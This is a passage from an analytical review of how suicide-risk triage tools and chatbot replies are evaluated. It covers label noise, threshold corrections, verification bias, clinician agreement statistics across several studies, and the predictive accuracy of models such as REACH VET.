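Each of these clinicians finds 80% of the people at risk, even though their kappa of 0.16 suggests they are close to guessing. In a population with 30% prevalence, the same two clinicians would agree on fewer cases (86%) but have a higher kappa (0.65). Alkhattab and Bokhary cite two dental specialists who disagreed on 22% of teeth and still had a kappa of 0.56. A kappa from a psychiatric ward is therefore not comparable to one from a school. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) notes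 that the mix of ratings affects the figures even within its own results.

Kappa is still more informative for triage than the overall agreement rate. That rate is 94%, but when one of these clinicians labels a person as at risk, the other agrees only 19% of the time. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses the experts' kappa to correct a test's measured accuracy. But no measure of agreement can show that the labels are right. Two clinicians who trained together and are alarmed by the same phrases could have a high kappa and be wrong about the same people.

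### How label errors move the threshold

Label errors also get into any model that learns from the labels. Let a be the share of people not at risk whom clinicians wrongly label as at risk, and b the share of people at risk whom they wrongly clear. A person whose true probability of being at risk is t can receive an "at risk" label in two ways. Either they are at risk and the clinician notices, which has probability t × (1 − b), or they are not at risk and the clinician errs, which has probability (1 − t) × a. The sum is

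(1 − a − b) × t + a

A model trained on these labels learns to predict the label, so it will give this score even if it is perfectly calibrated to its training data. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this result and shows that a service that wants to act at a true risk of t must set its cut-off at the score this formula gives.

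For the clinician in the example, a is 0.03 and b is 0.2. A true-risk threshold of 1% becomes 0.77 × 0.01 + 0.03, or 3.8%. A service that kept its cut-off at 1% would flag everyone, because even a person with no risk scores 3%. High thresholds fall instead. The 20% threshold for involuntary admission from the last section becomes 18.4%, and a service that left it at 20% would act only when true risk reached about 22%.

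The low thresholds are very close together. True risks of 0.1% and 2% correspond to scores of 3.1% and 4.5%, so a small mistake about a has large effects. If the service believes a is 3% but a is really 2.5%, its 3.8% cut-off corresponds to a true risk of 1.6%. If a is really 3.5%, the cut-off corresponds to 0.35%, and if a is 4%, the service flags everyone again.

Unreliable labels affect ranking much less. The formula rises steadily with t, so a person with a higher true risk still gets a higher score, and a service that calls the 500 highest-scoring people each month should call the same 500 as it would with accurate labels. The usual measure of ranking, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person at risk scores higher than a randomly chosen person who is not. Menon and colleagues show that noisy labels pull the measured AUC towards 0.5, the value for random scores. With the example's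 labels, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.58, although its ranking would be just as good.

They tested this by randomly flipping labels in standard datasets, training models on the flipped labels, and scoring those models against the correct ones. On a dataset of spam and legitimate emails, flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other lowered the AUC only from 0.975 to 0.951.

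However, random flips are a mild kind of error. The formula assumes that a and b are the same for everybody. A later paper, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), covers labels whose errors depend on the case. If clinicians wrongly give positive labels to 10% of people who have been in a psychiatric hospital and 1% of those who have not, the model will rank former patients too high, and no single cut-off can correct this.

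Menon and colleagues also propose a way to estimate a and b without any correct labels. If some people are certainly not at risk and others certainly are, the lowest score the model gives anyone equals a, and the highest equals 1 − b. This might work for ideation, since some messages state a plan outright and others are about homework. It cannot work for predicting an attempt within 90 days, because nobody is certain to make one. The highest score would be low because the future is uncertain, and the method would wrongly count that uncertainty as labeling error by clinicians.

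### Statistical corrections and what they assume

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, runs the same formula backwards. It estimates true prevalence from the share of people labelled at risk:

prevalence = (share labelled + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ 0.77 = 1%, the correct figure. Researchers now widely use this correction when one AI system grades another's output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the AI judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. That is reasonable when the human labels can be treated as correct, but in suicide-risk triage they are in doubt. The sample would need a more reliable reference than a clinician's opinion, and anyone who had one would want to use it for the whole test.

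The correction is also unreliable when cases are rare. If the clinician's specificity were 97.5% instead of 97%, the corrected prevalence from the same labels would be 1.6%, and at 96% it would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to count overlapping comments in peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the corrected estimate was also zero.

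*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives corrections for a tool's sensitivity and specificity, assuming that the tool and the reference err independently. Applying the same logic to the example recovers the true sensitivity of 90% if the researcher knows that the clinician's specificity is 97%. If the researcher assumes 96.5% instead, the corrected sensitivity is an impossible 246%. Assuming 97.5% gives 57%, an error the researcher could miss. To estimate the clinician's specificity to within half a percentage point, the researcher would have to test the clinician on about 4,500 people known not to be at risk.

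Reporting the whole range of possible answers is more candid. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads brain scans for strokes, recalculated the software's accuracy over a range of plausible error rates for the radiologists and excluded combinations that implied negative numbers of patients. In the triage example, this approach would show that the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 57% to 90%, even if the clinician's specificity is known to be between 97% and 97.5%.

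Borrowing error rates from another study is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well an AI judge marked two language models' answers to the same biology questions, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A correction that assumed the judge's error rates were the same for both models could rank the wrong model first in biology with high confidence. A clinician's error rates probably differ at least as much between a face-to-face interview and a pupil's search history.

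Other methods are designed to estimate the error rates and the true labels together. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, needs several raters per case. It starts with a guess at each case's true label, such as the majority view, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Hui and Walter's 1980 method is a form of latent class analysis. It needs only two tests, here the tool and one clinician, but it requires two populations with different prevalence.

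Both methods need at least as many independent figures as unknowns. Two tests in one population give four combinations of results, which supply three independent figures. There are five unknowns: the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. A second population adds three figures but only one unknown, its prevalence, so there are six equations for six unknowns and they can be solved. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations, and Fiedler's results call that into question.

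In their basic forms, latent class models assume that errors are independent. Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* uses simulations to study models that do so. But these terms add unknowns. In the design described in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, three test results per patient supply seven independent figures, while the full model has thirteen unknowns. The review makes the problem solvable by assuming, among other things, that the reference test never gives a false positive. That is plausible for a recorded cancer diagnosis, but for a clinician's judgment of suicide risk it would rule out the most damaging kind of error. If the raters share errors that the model has no terms for, the model will treat whatever they agree on as true.

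The last remedy is to keep the spread of ratings instead of a single label. If three of five clinicians think someone is at risk, the training label becomes 0.6. This keeps information that a majority vote discards, and Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend something similar for dental images. But the share of clinicians who would flag a person is not that person's probability of being at risk. With the two clinicians above, a person whom both flag has an 88% probability of being at risk, while a person whom only one flags has a 5% probability, despite a training label of 0.5. A model trained on such shares therefore needs the same threshold adjustment as before.

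### When raters differ in principle

All these methods assume that each case has a true label, which raters perceive with some error. But some cases have no true label until someone decides what counts as "at risk", for instance whether passive ideation does. If half of all clinicians count it and half do not, about half the raters will flag a person who expresses it, however many raters the study has. A Dawid–Skene model would detect the two groups of raters and count the smaller group's judgments as errors.

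Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that much disagreement among psychiatrists is of this kind. They asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists agreed poorly, and least of all on some of the most dangerous subjects. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for being clear about the AI's limits, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Interviews afterwards showed that this was because the stricter psychiatrist wanted every reply to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was content if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores to 3 would represent neither view.

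The three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies, not people's risk, and they are too few to show how common each view is. A clearer rubric that said whether an explicit reminder was necessary would probably have removed this dispute. But whoever wrote the rubric would have had to choose a side, and the resulting agreement would not be evidence that the choice was right.

In triage, a yes-or-no label also combines a judgment of the patient's risk with a judgment of how much risk counts as "high". Two clinicians may both put a patient's risk at 2% and still give different labels, because one worries more about missing a case and the other about an unnecessary admission. Correcting the labels for error would treat that difference in values as a mistake, and the service would end up applying its own threshold to scores that already reflect the raters' thresholds. Asking raters for a probability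 would at least separate the two judgments.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers preserve disagreement in training instead of averaging it away. A service would then know that a case is contested, and perhaps why, but it would still have to decide whether to act. For a contested case, that means choosing whose definition to use.

### When the flag affects the label

So far the clinician has labelled everyone. In practice, staff usually check the people the system has flagged and few or none of the others. This causes verification bias, which makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* both describe.

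Checking flagged people more often than unflagged people can greatly distort measured sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a service uses a perfect reference to check all 5,850 people flagged by the tool in the example and a random 2% of the 94,150 it did not flag. The service confirms 900 true cases among the flagged people and should expect to find two among the 1,883 unflagged people it checks. If it pools these results without adjusting for the different checking rates, sensitivity appears to be 99.8% and specificity 28%. PPV remains correct because the service checked everyone who was flagged. A company whose reviewers see only flagged conversations can estimate its PPV but has no information about the cases it misses.

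The usual correction is to count each unflagged person in the sample 50 times, because the service checked one in 50. Two cases then become 100, and sensitivity comes out at the correct 90%. But a sample that would contain two cases on average will often contain none, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, or four, which gives 82%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reaches the conclusion in its title for this situation, in which the test misses few people and the sample therefore contains very few misses. The only real solution is to check more unflagged people, which is expensive when cases are rare.

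A related problem arises when a service checks flagged and unflagged people differently. It might interview everyone it flags, for example, but learn about the others only if they later go to hospital. A person with severe suicidal thoughts who never goes to hospital then counts as a case if the tool flagged them and as a correct negative if it did not. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this differential verification and notes that it can bias results in either direction.

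Prevention also distorts measured error rates when the label is a later event, such as an attempt. If the 900 people at risk whom the tool flags would all have attempted suicide without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of those attempts, the records will contain only the other 450. The tool's PPV will appear as 7.7% instead of 15.4%, and its sensitivity as 82% instead of 90%. If follow-up prevented every attempt, every flag would look like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same effect with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat the patients it identifies, their blood pressure never drops, and the model seems to have exaggerated the risk.

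Retraining can make this dangerous. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* observes that a model's predictions describe patients who did not receive the help that the model now triggers. For example, a group might have a risk of 1.2%, just above a 1% threshold, which follow-up halves to 0.6%. A new model trained on the latest records would estimate their risk at 0.6% and stop flagging them, so they would lose the follow-up and their risk would return to 1.2%. To avoid this, developers can keep the records from before the launch, or run the tool silently for a period, scoring people without showing staff the scores. A silent run gives clean data, but for those weeks or months the service has warnings about people in danger and does not act on them.

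## How far clinicians agree when they rate the same case

Published figures for agreement among mental-health clinicians range from below chance to nearly perfect. In most of the recent studies, clinicians rated a chatbot's reply. In a smaller number of studies, they rated how much danger a person was in, which is closer to what a triage system has to decide.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

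The lowest agreement figures come from Jafari and colleagues, whose psychiatrists disagreed sharply about AI disclaimers. The researchers wrote messages covering ten kinds of risk, from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and varied the severity of the problem and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, scoring eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote them.

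The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies ÷ (variance between replies + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Variance between raters arises when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another. The remaining variance covers everything else, including carelessness and one psychiatrist's dislike of a particular reply. An ICC of 1 means the ratings depend only on the reply.

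Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It uses the same scale as kappa, but it works with any number of raters and can count a three-point gap between ratings as worse than a one-point gap.

| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
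|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Every ICC for a single psychiatrist is below 0.40, the study's cutoff for poor reliability. With all factors pooled, the ICC was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of the three. By the same calculation, it would take the average of nine psychiatrists' ratings to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, and the average of 32 for boundaries. Even then, the result would be a stable measure only of what such psychiatrists think on average.

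Only the alpha for boundaries is clearly below zero. A constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, they always disagree, but two ratings drawn at random from the pool would disagree only half the time, so alpha is −1. On boundaries, one psychiatrist averaged 2.1 and another 3.8. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low, but the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended weakly to rise and fall together.

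The study's most quoted finding is that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although their ratings varied very slightly more for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The mean absolute deviation was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.14 points is small on a five-point scale.

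In interviews after the rating, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, passed most harmless replies even if they were unhelpful, and gave the highest ratings (average 4.19). Another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and never try again (average 3.76). The third looked for cultural context and clear statements of what an AI cannot do (average 3.64).

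These accounts are plausible, but the interviewers asked people to explain ratings they had already given. The third psychiatrist's position is also less clear than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They interpret this psychiatrist's scores on the two harm factors, about 4.75 out of 5, as unusual concern about harm. But on the printed rubric, a 5 means the reply has no foreseeable harm, so a psychiatrist who followed it would have been the least concerned of the three.

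### Studies that found better agreement

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the validation study for Spring Health's VERA-MH test, reports much higher reliability. Language models played ten invented users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on the test's five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. Their overall alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 336 of the 450 cases.

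The most common disagreement, accounting for 63 of 229, was between a rating of best practice and one of high potential for harm. The form has 30 items, and a single serious failing puts a whole dimension in the harmful category, so two clinicians who differ on one item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

GPT-4o then rated the same conversations using the same form. When the researchers treated it as one more rater beside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, about the same as for the clinicians alone. Its alpha against the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, higher than the clinicians' alpha with one another, but a majority view is easier to match because taking the majority removes some individual mistakes.

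The judge underestimated the potential for harm in 61 of 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians' ratings and overestimated it in 53. Harm here means what the chatbot's behaviour might cause, not the user's own level of risk. The 61 underestimates were 4.5% of all comparisons, but the clinicians gave the harmful rating only about 323 times, so the judge missed nearly one in five of those. The four AI judges in the study caught between 77% and 85% of harmful ratings when compared with the majority view.

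The authors and the six clinicians all work for Spring Health, and the authors own shares in it. The clinicians trained for the task and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The authors acknowledge that a shared employer may have inflated agreement, and that clinicians elsewhere without such training might agree less.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three mental-health experts record whether an LLM's reply did each of five things: name the danger, express empathy, encourage the user to seek help, give a specific resource, and invite the user to keep talking. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) re-analysed those ratings in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* and found kappas from 0.64 to 0.82. The experts agreed most on whether a reply gave a specific resource, such as a helpline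 number. They agreed least on whether it explicitly recognised the danger, which takes more interpretation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives only raw percentage agreement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental-health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. That range could reflect moderate agreement or agreement barely better than chance, because kappa depends on the share of replies the experts considered undesirable, which OpenAI does not report. If the share was half, two experts would agree on 50% of replies by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If it was a fifth, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

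The percentages also limit how much a single expert's verdicts can show. If every reply has a correct verdict and experts err independently, equally often in both directions, then agreement of 71% to 77% implies that each expert is right 82% to 87% of the time. Even a perfect automatic grader would match any one expert only that often.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | What the clinicians judged | Scale | Raters | Agreement |
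|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Quality and safety on eight factors | 1 to 5 | Three psychiatrists, chosen to be diverse | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Specific behaviours, grouped into five dimensions | Four categories | Six clinicians from one company, three per conversation | Alpha 0.77 |
| Judd and colleagues, re-analysing earlier ratings | Presence of five behaviours | Yes or no | Three mental-health experts | Kappa 0.64–0.82 |
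| OpenAI | Whether the reply was desirable | Yes or no | Number per reply not given | 71–77%, not corrected for chance |

Part of the gap must come from what the raters had to judge. It is easier to agree that a reply contains a phone number than that it deserves 4 out of 5 for empathy. Even among the five yes-or-no codes, agreement fell as the need for interpretation rose. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also agreed most on active listening and actionability, for which the rubric includes visible features such as follow-up questions and concrete steps, but the ICCs were still 0.30 or less.

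The range of cases matters too, because ICC, alpha and kappa all tend to fall when the cases resemble one another. If the variance in the true quality of a set of replies is three times the variance of the raters' errors, the ICC is 0.75. If the same raters made errors of the same size on a more uniform set, where the variance in true quality was only a third of the error variance, the ICC would be 0.25. Jafari and colleagues used current chatbots that rarely said anything dangerous, and at least one psychiatrist put nearly all the harm scores close to the top of the scale. Spring Health designed its users to cover every level of risk, and its clinicians used all four categories often. Its headline figure also pools the five dimensions, so it partly reflects the clinicians' shared knowledge that chatbots fail more often on some dimensions than on others.

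The choice of raters probably widened the gap. Jafari and colleagues recruited psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical backgrounds. In a panel of three, one unusual rater is in two of the three pairs and can lower the overall agreement alone. Raters in both that study and Spring Health's attended calibration sessions, so calibration alone does not guarantee good agreement, but Spring Health's raters got more of it, with feedback throughout. No study has varied one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

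### Principled disagreement or a loose rubric

Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement is principled. They point out that the psychiatrists had already calibrated, that the interviews revealed coherent positions, and that asking raters to settle their differences assumes there is a right answer.

A tighter rubric would still have removed part of the disagreement, at least on boundaries. Under the study's rubric, a reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. Asking separately about the disclaimer and the recommendation would probably have brought the psychiatrists close to full agreement on what each reply contained.

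VERA-MH specifies in advance that a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI is suboptimal, with low potential for harm. Whether a missing disclaimer matters is a choice for whoever writes the rubric, and Spring Health's clinicians could apply this rule consistently whether or not they agreed with it.

The evidence that psychiatrists disagree on principle is weaker for suicide itself. Jafari and colleagues say the wider spread in suicide ratings "likely" reflects different tolerances for risk, but they do not trace the ratings of particular suicide replies to the three philosophies. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so some of the apparent difference in philosophy may be inconsistency by individual raters, which the study could not measure.

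Tight rubrics can miss what makes a reply good or bad. In Shah and colleagues' results, ChatGPT, then running GPT-4.1, scored full marks for empathy. In one reply, it told a user who heard voices urging them to do awful things that it was really sorry, that it was unable to provide the support they needed, and that they should talk to a professional. This satisfies a code for expressing concern, but it may also be the kind of reply that makes someone close the chat.

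Other factors are hard to include in any rubric for single replies. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study remarked that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater has to imagine who is reading it. Raters also can't tell from the text whether the user later seeks treatment or stays in it.

Raters can also agree well without clinical judgment. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters reached substantial agreement about replies to users with psychosis by applying criteria developed with clinicians. Using domain experts as raters was planned for future work. Clear criteria can produce consistent labels from people without specialist training, but those labels can still be wrong if the criteria are poor.

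A reasonable compromise is to score what a reply contains with a precise rubric and ask clinicians separately whether the whole reply would help, without averaging the two ratings. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking raters to state their clinical approach before they begin, and sending cases on which the raters disagree to human review.

### Agreement on a person's level of risk

The figures above are for ratings of chatbot replies, which raters can judge from the text alone. They may not apply to ratings of a person's risk, which require inferring something the text may not contain.

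Clinicians' agreement on risk is highest for social-media posts. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist assigned each post to one of four levels: a mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, passive ideation or serious distress, active ideation with signs such as planning, and an attempt or acute crisis. Two other psychiatrists then rated 20 of the posts using only the written definitions, with no training session. The kappas for the three pairs of raters were between 0.94 and 0.96.

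Those kappas look more impressive than they are, partly because they use quadratic weights, which count a one-level disagreement as only a ninth as serious as a three-level one. Each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts, always by one level. With three disagreements in 20, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The collectors had also favoured posts from the ends of the scale, and only about a tenth of the full collection fell into the passive-ideation level, so a sample of 20 would contain about two such posts. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the check has little power to detect disagreement over the boundary between passive ideation and active planning, which was also the hardest boundary for every automated method they tested. The labels on the other 496 posts rest on one psychiatrist's opinion.

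Short written case descriptions (vignettes) have produced much lower agreement. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which trained psychotherapists and psychology students classified such cases by suicide risk. Agreement was low in both groups, and lower for moderate risk than for low or high risk. The psychotherapists were only moderately consistent with their own ratings, so at least part of the disagreement in this task is noise rather than a difference of principle.

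Weak agreement at moderate risk is a particular problem for triage because a threshold often has to fall in the middle of the scale. A high overall kappa may come mostly from obvious cases at either end, so the labels may still be unreliable in the range where a small change in the threshold changes who gets help.

Torino and colleagues plan to test whether structure helps. They will randomly assign ten groups of people, from psychiatrists to members of the public, either to rate vignettes unaided or to use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of screening questions, after reading about five minutes of training material. The unaided raters will use a nine-point scale and the others three categories, so the result may depend partly on how the researchers convert one into the other. The follow-up two weeks later will use a new random set of vignettes, so it will mostly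 measure whether people keep the same general tendency, not whether they give the same case the same rating.

Raters using structured assessments have agreed closely in some clinical settings. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV* reports an ICC of 0.86 for the final judgment of suicide risk across 30 cases, using a risk-assessment tool for young people in Dutch secure care. The raters agreed far less on the total scores for the young people's vulnerabilities (0.46) and strengths (0.29), so they seem to have reached the same conclusion about suicide without agreeing on much of the evidence they were supposed to weigh. *Identifying subtypes of suicidality* reports ICCs from 0.83 to 0.96 for 75 emergency psychiatric cases, but its raters judged the type of suicidality, not its severity.

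Reviewers can also disagree about what patient notes contain, which adds another source of error. In *Adolescent suicide assessment and management in primary care*, two reviewers who read the same charts had a pooled kappa of 0.54 across all the information they extracted, not just the level of risk.

Spring Health's clinicians also rated the simulated users' suicide risk. Their ratings matched the researchers' specified level 72% of the time, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were below it. Either the clinicians underestimated the risk or the language models simulated the users' risk too mildly, and the results cannot show which.

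*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how agreement differs from accuracy. It compared GPT-4 with six senior clinicians at a US telehealth company. The clinicians read what new patients had written about how they felt, usually a few dozen words, and predicted whether each patient would report suicidal ideation with a plan. Of the 340 patients in the main comparison, 140 had reported a plan when they joined and 200 never reported suicidal thoughts.

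All six clinicians agreed on 161 of the 340 patients. Lee and colleagues do not report a kappa among the clinicians, but their published counts imply one of about 0.47. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different thresholds. One psychiatrist flagged 56 patients, with a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 95%. Another flagged 154, with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 69%. Models trained on these two psychiatrists' labels would learn very different definitions of "high risk".

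GPT-4 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.49. When the researchers also told it whether each patient had attempted suicide before, the number of patients it flagged among the 200 without suicidal thoughts rose from 59 to 98, and its average kappa fell to 0.39. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

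The six clinicians unanimously cleared 22 of the 140 patients who had a suicide plan at the time. Lee and colleagues also tested them on 120 patients who reported a plan only later in treatment. The clinicians all agreed on 48 of these patients, and for 36 of the 48 they wrongly predicted that the patient would not report a plan.

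## How accurately models predict suicide in past records

Testing a model against what later happened to patients avoids most of the disagreement between clinicians. Researchers give the model only the health record entries made before a certain past date, then check which patients later died by suicide or needed treatment for self-harm. Two large reviews of such studies, published within a month of each other in 2025, found similar accuracy but drew nearly opposite conclusions.

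### Pooled results from 53 studies

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. If a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flags the top 5% of scores.

| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
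|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The 82% figure is unrealistic because it comes from case-control studies. These compare people who harmed themselves with a separately chosen group who did not, and the two groups can be far too easy to tell apart. One Turkish study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Judging by their titles, at least two others tested whether software could find self-harm that staff had already recorded, which is not prediction. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the typical model missed more than half of the cases.

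To show how PPV varies between populations, Spittal and colleagues used the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). It says how many times likelier the model is to flag a person who will have the outcome than a person who will not, and it multiplies the odds. If 2% of a group will die by suicide, the odds are 2 to 98. A flag from a model with a ratio of 10 raises them to 20 to 98, which is a probability of 17%. The pooled ratios ran from 6.5 to 9.9, so a ratio of 10 is slightly generous:

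| Outcome within a year | Prevalence | PPV at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

Predicting over a shorter period lowers all of these figures. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric ward, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks, when extra help would be most useful. The PPV for those four weeks would be about 18%.

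The pooled PPV of 6% for suicide assumes a prevalence of 0.7%, an average across groups so different that the figure does not describe any real clinic. The groups include Iranian patients who had already attempted suicide, 8.4% of whom died by suicide, and millions of US mental-health visits, fewer than one in 2,000 of which preceded a suicide within 90 days. In three of the large US studies, PPV was 0.3%. Another US model has a likelihood ratio of 853 in the data, while models built on much the same records have ratios of 7 to 13. The 853 looks like an extraction error, and if it is, the pooled ratio for suicide is probably somewhat too high.

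### How models perform on new patients

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, the Oxford review that identified five sound models, covered 167 models, including many built with conventional statistics. The median AUC was 0.82 when developers tested their own models and 0.81 in 29 tests on outside data, which is comparable to models in heart and lung medicine. These figures are consistent with the PPVs above because AUC measures only how well a model ranks people and does not depend on how rare the outcome is.

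The 0.81 offers limited reassurance because only 14 of the 167 models had any outside test, and researchers presumably chose the more promising ones. All but three of the 29 outside tests used American data. The reviewers rated every development study and 27 of the 29 outside tests at high risk of bias. The other two tests were both of OxMIS, the Oxford tool for people with severe mental illness. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies they reviewed at low risk of bias.

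Small samples were a common fault. The median model had fewer than two recorded cases for each predictor its developers tried, while the reviewers' rating tool sets a minimum of ten. With so few cases, a model can easily learn coincidences. Some models were also impossible to use in practice because their developers chose which records to include by the date of the suicide attempt. For people who attempted suicide, they included everything recorded up to the attempt, and for everyone else, everything up to an arbitrary date or the last visit. Clinicians cannot select a current patient's records this way because they do not know the date of a future attempt.

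Developers neglected calibration most, checking it for only 15 models. For 41 models, they rebalanced the training data so that suicide or self-harm looked far more common than it is, and they corrected the scores afterwards for only one. A 1% threshold would have no clear meaning for the other 40.

The five models that held up are OxMIS and four by Gregory Simon's group, built on the records of the seven US health systems described at the start. But in an outside test, Simon's two models for suicide deaths overestimated risk two- to fourfold among the highest-scoring 0.5%. A score of 2% in that group might mean a real risk of 0.5% to 1%.

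### REACH VET

The version of REACH VET that the Veterans Health Administration (VA) used until 2025 was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors. It had 61 of them, cut down from 381 with little loss, including diagnoses, medication, past attempts and use of health services. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction model*, applied it to the records of about 6.3 million patients in each of five months of 2018, and counted what happened in the following 30 days. The monthly averages were:

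| | Suicide deaths | Attempts and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among all patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Cases among the 6,276 flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Highest possible PPV | about 2.8% | about 36% |
| Share of cases missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

PPV for deaths could not have exceeded about 2.8%, because the programme flags the top 0.1% regardless of how many people will die. Even if the model had flagged all 179 people who died by suicide that month, the other 6,097 flags would have gone to people who did not, and 179 ÷ 6,276 is about 2.8%. When the number of flags is fixed, PPV equals sensitivity multiplied by this maximum. The model found 1.9% of the deaths, so it reached 1.9% of the maximum PPV.

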